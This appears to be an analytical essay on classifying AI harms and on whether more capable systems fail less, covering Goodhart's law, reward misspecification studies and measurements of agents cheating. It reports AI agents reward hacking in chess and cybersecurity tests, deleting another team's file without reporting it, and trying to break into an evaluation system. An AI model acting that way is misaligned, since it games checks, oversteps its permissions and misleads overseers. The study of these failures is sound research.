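
Either a correct translation of "good morning" or an officer who read Arabic would have prevented the translation arrest. The case can therefore be classified as a capability failure, because the system mistranslated the phrase, or as a deployment failure, because no officer who could read the original checked it. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in most of the cases where lawyers or others presented AI's false information in court, since the system had to invent the information and a person had to submit it without checking.

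The GPT-4o update may have been even more complicated. OpenAI said that changes that each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the flattery, and Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to the company. Suppose an update makes three changes, each of which adds 2 points to a model's flattery score, and users start to object above 5. Together the changes produce 6 points, but any two produce 4. Removing any one of the three would have prevented the complaints, so the test cannot identify one of them as the cause.

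In other cases no single change is enough. If a hospital installs the bed tool with the wrong target on its children's ward, where the tool is unsuitable, it has to both correct the target and move the tool back to the adult wards. Classifying the case as only a specification failure or only a deployment failure would miss one of the two problems.

Some safety researchers would object to looking for a faulty link. Popchanovska and colleagues describe Erik Hollnagel's view that ordinary variations in several steps can combine to cause an accident even when no single part fails. Nancy Leveson treats accidents as failures of control, in which a rule is missing or not enforced, or feedback is late or wrong. The one-change test is compatible with much of this, because the change that would have prevented the harm can be a check that nobody had thought to add. In the West Bank case, a reader of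 Arabic could have helped even if nothing at the police station had malfunctioned.

Their objection is stronger against the instruction to keep everything else the same, because people respond to changes. If Medicare paid a fixed fee for each review, a contractor could earn more by approving requests without reading them, and the pilot would no longer prevent waste.

When several fixes would have worked, it is usually most useful to record one that also prevents similar cases. Requiring a competent reader to check a post before police make an arrest applies to every post in the language, while correcting the translation of one greeting doesn't prevent other mistranslations. The table therefore counts the arrest as a deployment failure. A translation company could also reasonably record it as a capability failure, since it can improve its software but cannot tell the police how to make arrests.

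### Who set the threshold

The same face-match threshold can produce either kind of failure, even if the searches and the people wrongly listed are identical. British police chiefs raised their threshold and then lowered it again, so it was an operating setting, and the harm from lowering it is a deployment failure. If a supplier had instead fixed the threshold in the software and police could not change it, the supplier would have designed the system to report weaker matches than the police wanted, which is a specification failure.

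Ezell and colleagues describe a similar overlap for the rewards used to train AI agents. A reward function is part of the system, but the goal it represents comes from the task. They would put a factor in whichever category best helps people find a remedy, or in both. This approach works less well for a catalogue than for an investigation of a single case, because two editors could file identical cases under different headings, making the totals hard to interpret.

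naviHealth's reported target, to keep stays within 1 per cent of the forecast, is ambiguous in the same way. It applied to employees, not to the program. If the system is only the program, the target was part of how managers deployed it. If the system is the whole review procedure, including the staff, they gave that system the wrong objective.

A catalogue could avoid most of this confusion by recording which link would have had to change and who controlled it. An entry such as "threshold, set by the police" is more useful than "specification failure" or "deployment failure", and it stays true if someone later redefines the system. Outsiders often can't fill in even that much, because operators such as the British police may not disclose their settings.

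### When the operator got what it wanted

The test requires a replacement that still serves the purpose, so the result can depend on whose purpose is considered. If UnitedHealth's only aim was to spend less, no change could both serve that aim and remove the alleged harm, so the case would not count as a failure under the test. If the aim was to pay for necessary care, managers could have dropped the target for staff and still served that aim.

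The classification of the health-cost case does not depend on this choice, because total cost was a poor target both for finding the sickest patients and for saving money. The classifications of the GPT-4o and WISeR cases are also fairly secure. OpenAI itself rejected the GPT-4o result, and in the WISeR case, refusing useful care that Medicare covers would conflict with Medicare's stated aim.

The catalogues treat intent in a way that blurs this issue. MIT's scheme counts harm as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. An insurer that knowingly accepted wrongful refusals to save money would therefore fall into the same category as a criminal who clones a voice. The scheme has 416 intentional incidents but only 283 incidents in its domain for malicious actors, so at least 133 of the intentional ones lie outside that domain. Some of those may involve operators who got what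 they wanted, but others are probably ordinary misuse that the software classified as a different kind of harm.

CSET's early scheme had a narrower category, "deliberate or expected", for systems that behaved roughly as at least one of the people responsible for them expected. It contained 4 incidents, compared with 72 accidents and 24 that were unclear. Operators seldom disclose that they expected to harm people, so an outside annotator will usually have to choose "unclear". The Lokken case may be an exception, because the court has ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the developers' goals for nH Predict.

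## Whether more capable systems make these failures rarer

Whether failures become rarer as AI improves depends on what causes them. A better translation program would have translated "good morning" correctly, and Israeli police would have had no reason to arrest the man who wrote it. But a system that predicted medical costs more accurately would still have overlooked sick patients whose care cost little. Two general arguments about whether improvement makes failures rarer lead to opposite conclusions.

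The optimistic argument is:

1. Harmful results come mostly from systems that miss context or misread what people want.
2. More capable systems are better at recognising context and intent.
3. A system that recognises what people want will do it.
4. So these failures become rarer as systems become more capable.

The pessimistic argument is:

1. A system pursues a proxy, which differs from the real purpose in some situations.
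2. A more capable system finds more ways to raise the proxy, including ones its designers never considered.
3. Some of these ways damage the purpose.
4. So these failures become worse as systems become more capable.

Machine translation has improved greatly since 2018, and newer face recognition algorithms make far fewer errors. These improvements support the optimists, but the optimists also assume that a system acts on what it recognises. The health-cost algorithm could not have done this, because it was trained only to predict cost accurately. The pessimists assume that the proxy stays the same while the system improves, but developers can also use better models to find and correct a bad proxy.

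### Goodhart's law

The pessimistic argument is a version of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he said that a pattern in the data is likely to break down when policymakers start using it to control the economy. A popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The basketball example in the table comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019). The other examples come from Manheim and Garrabrant, who doubt whether the cobra story is true.

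| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the proxy also selects for its errors | A coach who picks players by height alone gets some tall people who play badly |
| Extremal | The proxy and the goal are related differently at extreme values | A wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for |
| Causal | Someone changes the proxy in a way that does not change the goal | A teacher raises pupils' marks without teaching them anything |
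| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the proxy | People offered a reward for dead cobras breed cobras |

Regressional error alone does not make harder optimisation harmful. Suppose a proxy equals the true value plus random noise, and the value and the noise are normally distributed around zero with the same variance. On average, half of any high score is then noise. An option that scores 10 has an expected true value of 5, and one that scores 20 has an expected true value of 10. These expected values are lower than the scores, but the higher-scoring option is still better on average.

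This changes if very large errors are common enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are more common, in a precise mathematical sense, than extreme true values, a higher score can mean a lower true value among the top scores. For example, if a hospital's risk score normally stops at 100, a score of 10,000 is probably a typing error, so the patient with the highest score may be quite healthy. The pessimistic argument therefore depends on an assumption about the proxy's worst errors, which developers can seldom check in advance.

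### Experiments with stronger optimisation

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested the pessimistic argument in four simulations: road traffic, a pandemic, an Atari game and insulin treatment for diabetes. The researchers wrote nine faulty rewards, trained neural networks of different sizes on them, and compared each network's *proxy reward*, which it was trained to raise, with its *true reward*, which measured what the designers wanted.

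For five of the nine faulty rewards, larger networks earned less true reward, and in four of those five the fall was sudden. In one simulation of cars joining a motorway, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks merged their car into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. The many cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose, but the passengers in the stopped car were stuck. A developer who had tested only small networks would have had no warning.

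Two of the five cases are less convincing because they depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the pandemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. It did worse only because the true reward included the political harm of restricting people before they saw signs of infection. In the diabetes simulation, the larger network reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but spent more on insulin than it saved on hospital visits. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, one emergency visit ($1,350) costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin ($0.32 each). A patient short of money might object to the extra cost, but many doctors would prefer the larger network.

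Greater capability did no harm in the Atari game when the proxy reward was for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, and they also earned more of the true reward, which was points scored.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied language models. Developers often train these with a *reward model*, a program that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. In one experiment, a language model wrote *n* answers to a question, and the researchers kept the one that a small reward model scored highest. The large model's score for that answer, which served as the true reward, followed the formula

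true reward = *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*)

Here *d* measures how far the selection moves the answers from the model's usual ones, *α* is the initial rate of improvement, and *β* is how quickly the small reward model's errors undo that improvement. The table shows the result for the illustrative values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | True reward |
|---|---|
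| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 |

When a small reward model picks the best answer, giving it more answers to choose from improves the result at first, then makes it worse, even though the model's score for the chosen answer keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose a formula for this pattern using data from up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

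With a larger reward model, the true reward reached a higher peak and fell more slowly afterwards. When a larger model wrote the answers, selection improved them less because they were better to begin with, but the true reward peaked at almost the same *d*, and the gap between predicted and actual reward was almost the same. More selection against a fixed proxy did harm, but using a more capable model to write the answers did not add to that harm, which is evidence against the simplest version of the pessimistic argument.

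Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of the model that writes the answers, both from the GPT-3 generation. They consider those models too weak to manipulate a reward model actively, and warn that the pattern may not hold for stronger ones. They also used a large reward model in place of real judges, so their experiment could not reveal the mistakes real judges make, such as the approval of flattery that contributed to the GPT-4o rollback.

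### Cheating by current agents

*Reward hacking* means cheating to satisfy a check without doing the task properly. An early comparison suggested that more capable models do it more often. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, told models to win at chess against an engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36 per cent of its runs, while the later o3 hacked it in 88 per cent and never won fairly (Ward, 2026, *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*).

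In later tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models hacking exercises with rules about what they could attack, and every model tried to break the rules in some runs. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, gives the rates as 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear trend with capability and concludes that training methods have a substantial effect.

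The widest comparison is *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. The table shows some of the results. The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

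| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the strongest models, and this suggests that capability is not the main cause of cheating.

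That doesn't show that capability prevents cheating. The two companies may have trained their models harder against it, and Gray Swan did not compare models that differed only in capability. Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, so differences between companies don't explain all of the variation. A low rate could also partly reflect agents that recognised they were in a test, or cheated in ways that Gray Swan missed.

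An experiment with explicit instructions gives better evidence on whether understanding is enough. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. One set did not mention cheating, another told the models to solve the tasks legitimately, and the strictest listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent.

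The fall of about three-quarters supports the optimists, because it suggests that much of the cheating came from unclear rules. But eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and a stricter prompt increased cheating in four models. A system can also recognise what people want without doing it. AISI found cases in which a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway.

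How often agents cheat also depends on their setting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When agents were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 34 per cent of those that saw a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected. Seeing a cheat did not make the models more capable, so an operator who lets agents share their work could cause far more cheating without changing the model.

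Even if models cheat no more often as they improve, their cheating can do more harm. In one AISI test, a setup mistake made the task impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure system. A weaker model might have been just as likely to cheat but unable to try this.

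Reports from ordinary use are less reliable. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents. Software sorted the reports into categories, and nobody verified them. Only 6.0 per cent involve reward hacking, while 43.4 per cent involve overeagerness and 17.2 per cent destructive actions. Users may report reward hacking less often because it is rare, or because they mistake successful cheating for finished work.

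### Systems that did not work

Both arguments assume that the system can do its job. Raji and colleagues reject that assumption, and add that critics who warn about AI's power can end up repeating its makers' advertising. Michigan's MIDAS system wrongly flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud, and one of them had to file for bankruptcy. A face recognition pilot by New York's transport authority had a reported error rate of 100 per cent, but the authority went ahead. Explaining these cases doesn't require a theory of misaligned aims, and a debate about aims could distract a buyer from asking whether the product works.

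Raji and colleagues selected their 283 cases from more than 800 because a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm, so the cases cannot show how much AI harm comes from systems that do not work. The cases also end in 2021, and many current systems are much better. The definition of failure is broad enough to include a hospital algorithm that put healthy patients ahead of sick ones, which an algorithm can do because it predicts the wrong thing very accurately.

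Some of these failures would persist however capable the systems became. Raji and colleagues give the example of software that claims to detect criminality from a person's face. A better model could not do this either, because a face does not contain that information.

Cheating can also make a system look more capable than it is. When given no instruction against cheating, the models Kouremetis tested passed 41.5 per cent of tasks on average but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. A buyer who relied on the pass rate would overestimate the models' ability by more than half. Earlier audits found much less cheating. NIST, for example, found it in 0.3 per cent of logs from a cybersecurity benchmark, but that figure includes logs of failed attempts, and NIST warns that its tool can miss cases.

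### Diagnostic skill and payment rules

In medicine, capability can improve greatly without affecting what an organisation rewards. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step by asking questions and ordering tests. It correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 304 very difficult published cases. General physicians were right 36 per cent of the time with reference materials and 22 per cent without, according to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent.

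The comparison excluded the specialists who would normally handle such difficult cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the cases were also simulated, so the study did not establish whether patients would fare better. Still, the gain over general physicians is large, and patients whose doctors miss a diagnosis could benefit greatly.

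If a contractor in Medicare's WISeR pilot had software that perfectly predicted which spinal injections would help, the contractor could more easily refuse only the useless ones. But it would have no more financial reason to do so, because it would still earn as much from refusing a useful injection as from refusing a useless one.

Better prediction could even make the incentive more harmful. If a refusal earns a contractor $1,720 unless the patient wins an appeal, it earns $860 on average when the patient has a 50 per cent chance of winning and $1,686 when the chance is 2 per cent. A contractor that could predict appeals would profit most by refusing the patients least likely to win one, such as those too ill or confused to try. There is no evidence that any contractor does this.

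The same skill would protect patients if Medicare used it to check refusals. If Medicare checks one refusal in 50, it has to deduct at least $86,000 for each wrong refusal it finds to cancel a gain of $1,720 from each wrong refusal. If accurate software let it check every refusal, a deduction of $1,720 would be enough. How better software affects patients therefore depends partly on who uses it and what they are paid for.

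### Which failures to expect

More capable systems should make fewer errors where the data contain the answer, as they do for many mistranslations and false face matches. But when a text doesn't give a doctor's gender, even a better translation program will have to guess it unless it prompts the user for it.

Greater capability has more mixed effects on specification failures. A more accurate model with a fixed target, such as medical cost, will keep making the same mistake, and may make it more consistently. A system that searches for new ways to raise its score can do more damage as it improves, as the larger networks did in the traffic simulation. Assistants that understand instructions better can avoid failures caused by vague wording, if their training also makes them act on that understanding. The low cheating rates of some current models suggest that developers can achieve much of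 this, at least in tests.

Deployment failures depend mostly on how people use the software. More accurate software gives careless users fewer errors to act on, but it doesn't make an investigator check an alibi. It may also encourage organisations to drop checks or use the software more often. If a face recognition program's false match rate fell by nine-tenths and police ran 25 times as many searches, the number of false matches would rise to two and a half times its previous level. More innocent people would then come under suspicion unless the police also checked the matches better.
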